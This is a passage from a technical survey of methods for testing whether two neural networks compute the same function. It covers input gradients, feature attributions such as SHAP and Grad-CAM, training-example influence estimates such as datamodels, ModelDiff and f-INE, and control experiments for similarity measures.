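Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested the score on ten small convolutional networks that differed only in seed. They compared eight layers of each network with eight layers of another. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer in the other network was in the same position, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance.

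| Method | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| S-RAS, 16 random directions | 71.7% |
| S-RAS, 768 random directions | 85.1% |
| S-RAS, the 768 directions in which the images vary most | 93.8% |
| Linear CKA, a standard comparison of activations | 94.4% |

S-RAS did not beat the older method, and its designers present the experiment as a sanity check. The experiment shows that sensitivity carries a consistent signal across seeds, but it is about corresponding layers, not whether whole networks compute the same function.

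Differences in sensitivity can reflect how networks were trained, not just the particular networks in which the differences were first found. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani compared ordinary ResNets with ResNets of the same architecture trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images. They found directions to which one group was more sensitive than the other and turned them into smooth image distortions. These distortions also separated the groups on new images and new networks, with average separations of 0.99 to 1.22 for three kinds of robust training. The separation between two of the robust methods was only 0.28.

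Averaging over the dataset can hide differences between the networks. Suppose $f$ reacts to colour in photographs of cats and to texture in photographs of dogs, while $g$ does the reverse. Their averages can be identical, giving a score of 1, even though their gradients are perpendicular on every photograph. The score also does not depend on sign, so $f$ and $-f$ match perfectly. A test of sameness should therefore use the score alongside the cosine for individual inputs. The score's advantages are that it detects differences in overall sensitivity and can compare layers of different sizes, because $G$ depends only on directions in the input.

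### Noisy gradients and what they leave out

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a neuron switches on or off, so the gradient at one input may differ from the gradients at nearby inputs. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added. This is equivalent to differentiating a blurred version of the function. In the sine example with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 removes almost all of the ripples, so the two functions have nearly the same gradient.

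Smoothing input gradients can change the conclusion drawn from them. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) examined which earlier words influence a language model's prediction of the next one. For one model, a single gradient-based estimate showed no peak of influence at the start of the text, but a peak appeared there after smoothing. In a follow-up analysis, smoothing removed oscillations that another gradient-based method had shown. Reporting both raw and smoothed similarity, with the same amount of noise for both networks, shows whether the networks disagree in small-scale variation or in the broader shape of their functions.

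Even a reliable gradient may not show which features a network uses. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built images from two blocks, one with a handwritten digit that determined the class and one with a meaningless pattern. The digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, apparently because the digit could have been in either place. The gradients of networks trained to resist misleading changes to the input highlighted only the digit. So two networks with similar gradients react similarly to small changes in the input, but may not rely on the same features.

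### Language models

Text cannot change by small amounts, but one can differentiate a language model's output with respect to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. Each model learns its own embeddings, which makes these gradients hard to compare. If one model uses 896 numbers per token and another uses 2,048, the cosine between their gradients is undefined. Even when the lengths match, the cosine is meaningless, because the seventh number in one model has no relation to the seventh in the other. For models that read numerical examples from a prompt, one can avoid this problem by differentiating with respect to the numbers in the examples.

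For ordinary text, the usual solution is to reduce each token's gradient to a single score. One option is the gradient's length, which does not change if the embedding space is rotated. Another is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which can be positive or negative and is unchanged by any invertible linear change of coordinates, but depends on the embedding space's origin. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows this dependence with images. Shifting all inputs by a constant and adjusting the network to compensate left raw gradients unchanged but altered gradient-times-input scores.

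Models may also divide the same text into different tokens. Maiorca and colleagues deal with this by giving each token's score to all the characters it covers. They then convert the scores to ranks and subtract the average for each part of the document, because a token's position affects its influence regardless of what the text says. Finally, they correlate the results separately for each document.

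They applied this to 16 models from six families, using the gradient of the log-probability of the token that actually came next. On average, a model's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the others. Among models with the same tokenizer, pairs with closer logits also had more similar gradient scores, as expected from their theorem.

A correlation of 0.77 is high for models from different developers, but it is weak evidence that any two of them compute the same function. Maiorca and colleagues found similar patterns of influence in models with quite different internal designs, which suggests that much of the agreement comes from the text, since some words matter more than others to any competent reader. The scores also omit direction, so two models can have the same score for a word but respond to it in opposite ways.

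## Comparing the features and training examples each network relies on

An input gradient measures how a network's output responds to tiny changes in the input, so it can miss important features. When a classifier already assigns a probability of nearly 100% to "cat" for a photograph, adding a little fur barely changes the output, although removing all the fur would. Feature attributions allow for larger changes and divide the credit for an output among the input features. Comparing two networks' attributions therefore helps to show whether they rely on the same features when they give the same answer. Training-example influence similarly measures how much an answer depends on each training example.

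### Three attribution methods

*Integrated gradients* starts from a reference input $b$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the total change in each feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + t(x-b)\big)\,dt.$$

The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

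*SHAP* uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ keep their values from $x$ and the others vary as they do in the data. A feature's attribution is the average change in $v$ when that feature joins a set of others:

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big].$$

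These attributions add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, so most software estimates each attribution from a random sample of them.

*Grad-CAM* works on convolutional networks. A late layer of such a network contains several grids of numbers, $A^1, A^2, \dots$, and each grid records where in the image some pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by its average gradient and adds the grids together:

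$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv},$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in a grid. It then enlarges $M$ to the size of the image. The usual version for classifiers also sets negative values to zero.

Integrated gradients and SHAP depend only on the function and the reference data, so two networks that compute the same function get identical attributions for the same reference data. Conversely, if two networks have the same integrated gradients for every input, their outputs differ by at most a constant.

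Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, because it uses the activations of an internal layer. Suppose two networks take a two-pixel image as input and both return $x_1 + x_2$. The first network's convolutional layer copies the pixels, and its output adds them. The second network's layer replaces each pixel with the sum of both, and its output averages the results. For the image (3, 1), the first network's layer contains (3, 1) and its Grad-CAM map is (3, 1), while the second network's layer contains (4, 4) and its map is (2, 2). Only the first map gives the left pixel more weight, although the two networks compute the same function.

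Two networks can also give the same score for an input but have different SHAP values or integrated gradients, because both methods also run the networks on other inputs. Let $f = x_1x_2$ and $g = 0.75(x_1 + x_2)$, with independent features that have mean zero. Both functions give 3 at (3, 1). SHAP, and integrated gradients with a reference of (0, 0), attribute 1.5 to each feature for $f$, but 2.25 and 0.75 for $g$. These attributions reflect a real difference between the functions, since $f$ gives 0 at (3, 0) and $g$ gives 2.25. With photographs, however, the other inputs may be half-darkened images that neither network would receive in use.

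### Scoring the agreement between two maps

Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the attributions. Spearman correlation replaces each attribution with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. A third option takes the sets $T_f$ and $T_g$ of the $k$ highest-ranked features and divides the number they share by the number in either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_k = \frac{|T_f \cap T_g|}{|T_f \cup T_g|}.$$

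IoU stands for "intersection over union". An IoU of 0.5 means the two sets share two-thirds of their features. Random rankings would give an IoU of about 0.03 for the top 5% of features and 0.14 for the top 25%.

These scores can disagree about which networks are alike. Suppose three networks approve the same loan, with the following attributions.

| Feature | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 10 | 10 |
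| Debts | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Savings | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Age | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Years in job | 1 | 4 | 1 |

| Score | $f$ and $g$ | $f$ and $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 1 |
| IoU of the top two features | 0.33 | 1 |

The Pearson correlation with $f$ is higher for $g$ than for $h$, because income dominates the attributions for both $f$ and $g$. The Spearman correlation between $f$ and $g$ is zero, because $g$ reverses the order of the other four features. The attributions for $h$ add up to 35 and those for $f$ to 20, so $h$'s output must be further above its reference value, but none of the similarity scores reflects this difference.

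Spearman correlation works well for a short list of meaningful features, such as the reasons a bank gives for refusing a loan. In a photograph, thousands of pixels may have attributions close to zero, and the mostly random order of these pixels can dominate the Spearman score. Pearson correlation or IoU is more informative in that case. IoU also depends on whether the "top" features are those with the largest positive attributions or the largest absolute attributions, so this choice should be made in advance.

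### Agreement after retraining

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) ran an early test of whether retraining a network changes its attributions. They trained image classifiers repeatedly, changing only the seed, the order of the data or the dropout rate, and computed SHAP and integrated-gradients maps for each. To compare two networks, they trained a logistic regression to tell which of the two had produced a given map. If the regression is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the pair's consistency is $1 - 2|a - 0.5|$. This is 1 if the regression performs at chance and 0 if it is always right.

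SHAP consistency was 0.07 for a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, 0 for a ResNet-18 trained on the same digits, and 0.33 for a larger network that read chest X-rays. Integrated gradients gave 0 for the convolutional network and 0.17 for the X-ray network. A support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem has a single best solution, scored 0.94.

These low scores do not show that the networks relied on different features. Suppose one network always gives a corner pixel an attribution of 0.001, another always gives it −0.001, and their maps are otherwise identical. A classifier could learn to tell the maps apart perfectly, so the consistency would be 0, although the Pearson correlation would be almost 1. The score can also be too high. Because the classifier has no information about which maps belong to the same image, two networks can score 1 with maps that are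 unrelated image by image, as long as the two collections look alike overall. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because they expected cosine similarity to miss small but important changes. They found that each training run's attributions are recognisably different, but the differences may be large or small.

### Agreement between different kinds of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares the SHAP values of accurate models from different classes using Spearman correlation. The main experiment used four tree-based models and a logistic regression, trained on 24 datasets that included medical records and credit applications. It compared the models only on the roughly 68% of test cases where all five predicted the same label. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.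 A second experiment added neural networks.

| Pair of models | Mean Spearman correlation | Share of comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree-based | 0.51 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.51 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that the class of model determines the explanation, and offers a proof that the gap between linear and tree-based models persists with unlimited data when features interact. The gap persists because a linear model cannot represent a product of features, as in the $x_1x_2$ example. The conclusion is much weaker for neural networks, as the paper acknowledges. Two neural networks had a correlation of 0.55, only slightly higher than the 0.51 between a neural network and a model of another class. Without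 a seed baseline, someone who found 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based model could easily blame the model class for disagreement that retraining alone would cause.

Another experiment in the same study shows how a seed baseline can fail. XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, had a correlation of exactly 1.000 with itself after a change of seed, compared with 0.37 with logistic regression. But XGBoost's default settings don't sample the data at random, so the new seed probably produced an identical model.

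The models in these comparisons agreed on labels, but their scores could still differ, so the results show only that matching labels do not guarantee matching attributions. Models that compute the same function have the same SHAP values if the reference data are the same.

### Agreement within and across architectures

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) compared attribution maps within and across architectures, using networks that predicted how authentic people find AI-generated images. They took six pretrained image networks, froze the weights and trained a small add-on for each one ten times, with new seeds and new divisions of the 1,367 images. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of the ten versions.

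| Architecture | Correlation of predictions | Correlation of Grad-CAM maps | IoU of the top 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| ResNet152 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| VGG19 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |

The DenseNet161 versions agreed more on their predictions than the VGG versions did, but much less on which pixels mattered most.

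The correlations of 0.99 are probably higher than full retraining would give. Grad-CAM takes a weighted sum of the grids in a convolutional layer, and freezing the weights made those grids identical in all ten versions, so only their weighting in the sum could change. Retraining the whole network from a new seed would change the grids too.

Agreement across architectures was lower. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten Grad-CAM maps for each architecture before comparing architectures, which should raise agreement by removing noise, but the correlations were only moderate. The two VGG networks' maps differed from those of the other four. The researchers also used LIME, which hides random patches of the image and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. LIME maps correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 within an architecture and much less across architectures.

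A third method, which hides a square around each pixel in turn, gave correlations near zero between architectures, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. The near-zero correlations are weak evidence that the networks differ. The method took about two hours per image for all 60 networks, so Re Depaolini and Hasson did not measure its agreement within an architecture. If two versions of one architecture also had correlations near zero, the cause would be noise in the method or the seed, not the architecture.

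The six architectures did not compute the same function. The average correlation between their predictions and the human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, and the VGG networks seemed to respond more to image quality than to authenticity. The study is good evidence that networks with similar accuracy can rely on different parts of an image, but it doesn't test networks whose outputs closely match.

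### Separating the networks from the method

Attribution methods that use random samples give a slightly different map each time, even for one network. This noise lowers the correlation between any two maps. To correct for it:

1. Use the same settings for both networks, including the reference input, the patches, the number of samples and the output to explain.
2. Run the method twice on each network with new random samples, and correlate the two maps. Call the results $r_{ff}$ and $r_{gg}$.
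3. Correlate a map from $f$ with a map from $g$, again with separate random samples, to get $r_{fg}$.
4. Estimate the correlation without noise as

$$\hat\rho_{fg} = \frac{r_{fg}}{\sqrt{r_{ff}\,r_{gg}}}.$$

5. Repeat the procedure for seed pairs from each recipe.

Suppose $r_{ff} = 0.64$ and $r_{gg} = 0.81$, so the denominator is 0.72. A measured correlation of 0.70 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.97, which suggests the networks hardly differ. A measured correlation of 0.36 gives 0.50, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. The correction assumes that the noise in the two maps is independent, and it becomes unstable when $r_{ff}$ or $r_{gg}$ is small.

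Sampling noise was a minor problem in Thackshanaramana's experiments. Repeated SHAP estimates for one model had a variance of at most 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. The choice of method mattered more. With SHAP, the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement was 0.26 over all 24 datasets, but it was 0.08 when Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five of them. Repeating a method cannot reveal an error it makes every time. LIME's linear model, for example, captured only about 43% to 60% of the variation in the image networks' scores. A second method is therefore a useful check on any conclusion.

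### From features to training examples

Two networks can highlight the same cat in a photograph but have learned different things about cats. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cat in an unusual pose. A network that relies on texture will depend on training photographs with similar fur, while one that relies on shape will depend on training photographs of similar poses.

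The influence of a training example $z_k$ is the difference it makes to some output $m$, such as the score for one test photograph:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) = m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus z_k)).$$

Here $\theta(D)$ stands for the weights after training on the dataset $D$, and $D \setminus z_k$ is the dataset without that example.

Retraining a network without a training example directly measures that example's influence, but a single retraining is almost useless because removing an example changes the later weight updates, which can alter a run as much as a new seed does. Suppose an example raises a predicted probability by 0.01 on average, and that probability has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds. Detecting the effect at the 5% level with 80% power would take about 1,600 runs with the example and 1,600 without it. Researchers have therefore developed estimates that require less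 computation.

**Influence functions** use calculus to predict the result of retraining. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, derive the method by gradually reducing the weight of one example in the training loss and working out how the lowest point of the loss moves. For $N$ training examples, this gives

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_k,$$

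where $\nabla \ell_k$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the weights. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes its curvature.

For example, suppose a one-parameter model estimates the mean of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$, averaged over the numbers. The estimate is 4, the Hessian is 1, and the gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The formula gives a drop of 1.5 in the mean when the 10 is removed, while the actual drop is 2. The approximation improves as the dataset grows.

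This derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it, which is not true of neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove, under different assumptions, that the formula approximates the effect of differentiating through a long random training run, so there is some reason to use it for neural networks.

**TRAK** treats a trained network as approximately linear in its weights, which turns the problem into a large logistic regression. For each example, it computes the gradient of the output with respect to the weights and compresses it into a short vector $\varphi$ by random projection. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the vectors for all the training examples, the scores for a test input $x$ are

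$$\tau(x) = \varphi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q,$$

where $Q$ is a diagonal matrix with one minus the probability of the correct label for each training example. TRAK averages the parts of this formula over several trained networks.

**Datamodels** estimate influence from a large number of real training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained networks on random halves of a training set. For one test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of training examples the network saw:

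$$\mathbb{E}[\text{margin}] \approx \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i\,\mathbf{1}[z_i \text{ in the training subset}].$$

The coefficient $\theta_i$ estimates how much example $i$ adds to the margin. A penalty on the size of the coefficients sets most of them to zero. Every run provides information about every example, so this method is far more efficient than removing examples one at a time.

The regressions' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of real networks trained on new random halves of the data. Ilyas and colleagues also used the regressions to identify small groups of highly influential training images. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, they could make the networks answer wrongly by removing fewer than 200 chosen images from the 50,000 in the training set.

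### A shared set of coordinates

Comparing networks by their weights or neurons requires matching the parts of one to the parts of the other. Influence scores don't require this matching when two recipes use the same training set, because the 500th score in each list refers to the same training example, whatever the architectures. They can be used to compare a convolutional network with a transformer, language models with different embedding sizes, or even a neural network with a decision tree. If the training sets only overlap, the comparison can use only the shared examples.

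The simplest score is the cosine between the two lists for one test input, averaged over many inputs. Shah and colleagues applied it to datamodels of CIFAR-10 classifiers. They found that networks trained with a high learning rate and small batches were more similar to narrower networks trained the same way than to networks of the same width trained with a low learning rate and large batches. In this comparison, learning rate and batch size affected how the networks used the training data more than width did.

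A datamodel describes the average behaviour of thousands of networks, so a score based on datamodels compares training recipes. To compare two particular networks, one has to compute influence functions or a similar estimate from each network's weights.

### ModelDiff

A low cosine shows that two recipes use the training data differently, but not which features are responsible. Shah and colleagues designed ModelDiff to find those features. It takes the following steps to look for features that recipe $A$ uses and recipe $B$ does not.

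1. Estimate a datamodel for every test image under both recipes, and scale each to length 1. Call them $\theta^A$ and $\theta^B$.
2. Subtract from $\theta^A$ the part that lies along $\theta^B$:

$$r = \theta^A - (\theta^A \cdot \theta^B)\,\theta^B.$$

3. Find the directions in which these remainders vary most across the test images, using principal component analysis. Each direction is a weighted combination of training examples.
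4. Check that each direction $u$ matters more to $A$ than to $B$, by comparing the sums of $(\theta^A \cdot u)^2$ and $(\theta^B \cdot u)^2$ over the test images.
5. Look at the test images whose remainders lie closest to the direction, and guess what feature they share.
6. Add that feature to other images, and measure how much it changes the predictions of networks from each recipe.

For example, with three training examples, let $\theta^A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $\theta^B = (1, 0, 0)$. Their cosine is 0.6. Subtracting the projection of $\theta^A$ onto $\theta^B$ leaves $(0, 0.8, 0)$, which shows that only $A$ uses the second example. The subtraction is not symmetric, so ModelDiff repeats the steps with the recipes swapped.

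The fifth step depends on human judgement, and people can see patterns that aren't there. The last step guards against this by testing the guess on real networks without the datamodels. Shah and colleagues averaged the effects over all test images and 500 networks per recipe.

| Recipes $A$ and $B$ | Added feature | Class | Change in probability, $A$ | Change in probability, $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
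| With and without random crops and flips | Spider web | Spider | +11 points | +1 |
| | Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14 | +2 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet and trained from scratch | Yellow patch | Land bird | Decrease | +12 |
| | Human face | Land bird | Up to +4 | No significant change |
| Low and high learning-rate noise | Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14 | +9 |
| | Bright and dark rectangles | Truck | +7 | +2 |

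The paper gives slightly different sizes for some effects in different places, such as 13 and 15 points for the spider web, but the direction is always the same. In the last pair of recipes, "low noise" means a learning rate of 0.02 with batches of 1,024 images, and "high noise" means 0.1 with batches of 256.

The recipes in each pair also differed in accuracy. For instance, the networks trained with crops and flips scored 89%, and those trained without them scored 81%. Comparing outputs would therefore have shown that the recipes were not equivalent. To test whether ModelDiff adds anything to such a comparison, Shah and colleagues reran it on only the test images for which the two recipes usually predict the same label. Five of the six directions hardly changed, with cosines of 0.98 or more between the old and new versions, and the human-face direction had a cosine of 0.74. Comparing influence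 can therefore reveal differences on inputs where the labels agree.

ModelDiff is better at finding differences than at showing that there are none. It looks for patterns that many test images share, so it can miss a feature that affects only a few. The person inspecting the images may also fail to recognise the feature. Estimation noise also makes the datamodels differ even when two recipes are identical. For one recipe, datamodels estimated from 5,000 networks and from 50,000 had an average cosine similarity only somewhat above 0.9. A suitable baseline can be obtained by splitting one recipe's networks into two halves, estimating datamodels from each half, and comparing them in the same way as the datamodels of the two recipes.

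### Influence scores change between runs

Methods that estimate influence from a single network have a more serious problem, because their scores can change substantially with the seed. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits in two orders that differed only in which of two images of the same digit came first. One of these images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Across more seeds, influence functions, TRAK and TracIn selected inconsistent sets of influential examples. TracIn, which needs less compute, adds up how closely the gradients for a training example and a test example align throughout training.

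Two networks may have unrelated influence scores simply because they were trained with different random seeds. Some of this variation is estimation error, and some may be real, since networks trained with different seeds may depend on different examples. A low cosine similarity between two networks' influence scores is therefore evidence of a difference between their training recipes only if networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds have a higher similarity.

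Averaging the scores over many seeds removes much of this variation, as it does for gradients. However, the averages describe the training recipes rather than the two original networks.

Average influence scores can also obscure important differences. Panda and colleagues imagine one training example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and another whose removal raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing, so both have the same average effect. To capture such differences, Mlodozeniec and colleagues define influence as the change in the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small regression problem, the example whose removal most changed this distribution was not the one whose removal most changed its mean. Removing it changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Two training recipes could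 therefore have identical average influence scores but differ in how individual examples affect the variation between runs.

The alternative is to test each score against the variation that training randomness would cause anyway. Panda and colleagues define influence by how easily one could tell from the output whether the example was in the training set. If a test wrongly reports that the example is missing with probability $\alpha$, and fails to notice that it is missing with probability $\beta$, the influence is

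$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. An influence of 0 means that removing the example makes no detectable difference. A test with 5% false alarms that misses half of the removals gives $\mu = 1.64$.

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so their method, f-INE, estimates it from gradients collected during one run and subtracts signals from an auxiliary network. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they added 50 training examples that were subtly hostile to Joe Biden. f-INE ranked more than 60% of these in its top 20% of examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across three seeds, relative to their size, than LESS's.

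This is encouraging, but three seeds is a small number, and the steps of one run are not a random sample of separate runs. f-INE also tries many thresholds and keeps the largest value of $\mu$, which biases scores away from zero even for examples with no influence.

### Choosing a method and paying for it

A comparison should use the same influence method on both networks, because different methods can give very different scores for a single network. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, internal activations, text embeddings from a separate model, or word overlap. Schoenegger and Roth used one method's scores for two training documents to predict which document another method would rank higher. Their predictions were consistently right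 more than 75% of the time only when both methods used the same kind of information, compared with 50% for guessing.

Of these methods, word overlap and separate embeddings are unsuitable for comparing networks because they depend on the texts and not on the network under study. Two networks would get identical scores from them, whatever they had learned.

The next table gives the computational requirements of each method. All except those for datamodels are based on Panda and colleagues. There are $n$ training examples, $d$ weights and $T$ passes through the data. TRAK uses $M$ networks and compresses each gradient to $k$ numbers.

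| Method | Extra training | Computation grows with | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | None | $nd^2 + d^3$ | One network |
| TracIn | None, if the run saved its intermediate weights | $Tnd$ | One training run |
| f-INE | One auxiliary network | $Tnd$ | One training run |
| TRAK | Up to $M$ networks | $M(nk^2 + k^3)$ | The average of $M$ networks |
| Datamodels | Thousands of networks or more | The number of training runs | A recipe |

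The exact formula for influence functions uses the Hessian, which is too large to compute for most networks. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its Hessian would fill about 500 terabytes. People therefore approximate the Hessian, which adds another source of error.

Datamodels don't require a Hessian, but they require training many networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 on halves of CIFAR-10. Each took 17 seconds on one A100, a data-centre GPU. A machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 a day, so the whole set would take about a week. ModelDiff used 120,000 networks per recipe to compare crops and flips, and 50,000 per recipe in its other two comparisons. At 17 seconds each, 50,000 networks would take one GPU about ten days, and 5,000 would take one day. Even 5,000 runs are impractical for a language model that takes weeks to train, so the remaining options are single-run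 methods and as many seed pairs as the budget allows.

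## Controls that rule out trivial correlation

Two networks' attribution maps may be highly correlated because both trace the edges in every photograph. Their scores may be highly correlated because both networks are accurate and give cats high scores and dogs low ones. Neither correlation shows that the networks learned the same function. A control repeats the comparison with the suspected cause removed, or with networks that have only that cause in common.

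| What might explain the score | Control | Result if the agreement is real |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks respond to structure that all inputs share | Mismatched inputs: compare $f$ on one input with $g$ on another | Much lower than for matched inputs |
| The networks share an architecture or preprocessing | Make the same comparison with untrained networks | Much lower than for trained networks |
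| Training on the same images has similar effects whatever the labels | Train both networks on shuffled labels | Much lower than with the true labels |
| Both networks follow the true label | Subtract class averages, or mismatch inputs only within a class | A clear correlation remains |
| Some inputs are easy for any network, or some other property of the input drives both | Remove that property by regression or partial correlation | A clear correlation remains |
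| The measure gives any two good networks a high score | Compare $f$ with an equally accurate network that uses a different rule | Lower than for $f$ and $g$ |
| The measure misses real agreement | Positive control: compare $f$ with a copy that has different weights and the same function | Close to the maximum |

These controls are needed in addition to the seed baseline and the chance correction for accuracy. Seed pairs share their images, labels and preprocessing, so a trivial cause can raise the seed baseline as much as it raises a cross pair's score.

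### A copy that computes the same function

The positive control is a sensible place to start because it requires no training. It compares a network with a copy whose neurons have been reordered or rescaled in a way that preserves the network's function. A measure of functional sameness should give the two its maximum score, apart from rounding error.

In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) applied this control to the image classifiers ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Armenta made 50 copies of each network, multiplying every neuron's output by a random factor between 0 and 2 and undoing the change later in the network. Across 25,000 photographs, the average distance between the copies' output probabilities and the original's was at most 0.001.

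Measures of internal activations did less well. The best known is linear CKA. If $A$ and $B$ hold two networks' activations, with one row per neuron, one column per input and every row centred on zero, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB^\top\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^\top\rVert_F}.$$

CKA is 1 when the two networks have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Rotating the activations doesn't change it, but rescaling each neuron separately can. Armenta's copies compute the same function as the original network, yet a version of CKA corrected for finite-sample bias averaged 0.90 to 0.94 for them. A score slightly below 1 therefore doesn't show that two networks compute different functions. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, is unaffected by any invertible linear change to the activations, so it would have scored these copies as identical.

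Input gradients pass the neuron-reordering control because they depend only on the function the network computes. Armenta multiplied each class's input gradient by the input and added a column for the biases, producing a table whose rows sum to the logits. Reordering neurons in ResNet-152 changed this table, through rounding error, by about 0.1% as much as an adversarial change to the image did. The last hidden layer's activations changed about as much from reordering as from adversarial changes.

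Some methods of measuring training-example influence can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Rescaling a neuron by a factor of 10 without changing the network's function makes the loss gradient 10 times smaller for the neuron's incoming weights and 10 times larger for its outgoing ones. TracIn depends on these gradients, so its scores change. The exact formula for influence functions gives the same scores because the Hessian changes to compensate, but an approximate Hessian may not.

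A measure can pass this test without depending only on the function. Grad-CAM passes because rescaling a channel multiplies its activations by some factor and divides their gradient by the same factor, but it gave different maps for the two small networks that both returned $x_1 + x_2$. Armenta acknowledges that copies with the same architecture cannot test whether a measure works across architectures. A harder test uses a pair like those two small networks, built by hand to compute one function in two ways.

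### Mismatched inputs

A measure can also pass the positive control because it is broken. Armenta tried a ninth measure, the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, but excluded it because the software returned exactly zero for every pair. Zero is the right distance for identical networks, so the positive control alone would not have revealed the failure.

Comparing the networks' results on mismatched inputs shows whether a measure can detect disagreement. This control runs both networks on the same list of inputs, puts $g$'s results in a random order and recomputes the score. After a thousand reorderings, the 95th percentile of these scores is a threshold that unrelated results would rarely exceed.

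The next table gives the range across the three networks for the four of Armenta's measures on which 1 means identical. The last column compares each trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture.

| Measure | Rescaled copy | Mismatched photographs | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, corrected for bias | 0.90–0.94 | Below 0.001 | 0.01–0.06 |
| Distance correlation | 0.91–0.97 | 0–0.02 | 0.13–0.30 |
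| Rank correlation of distances between inputs | 0.84–0.96 | −0.01–0 | 0.02–0.18 |
| Bures similarity | 0.92–0.96 | 0.26–0.29 | 0.13–0.38 |

Three of the eight working measures fell to zero on mismatched photographs, and a nonzero value from the other five was not necessarily a failure. One of the five was CKA expressed as an angle, which was almost exactly a right angle, as it should be for unrelated results. Three others were distances, which have no fixed value for unrelated results. For example, the distance between output probabilities on mismatched photographs was 0.63 for DenseNet-121 but only 0.20 for GoogLeNet. A distance of 0.20 would therefore suggest real agreement for DenseNet-121 but none for GoogLeNet.

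The main problem is with Bures similarity, which gave different architectures scores of 0.48 to 0.60. About half of this apparently moderate agreement appears even when the photographs don't match. Armenta declined to treat the scores as evidence of shared structure. The comparison with the controls is rough because they used 2,048 photographs and Bures similarity depends on the number of inputs.

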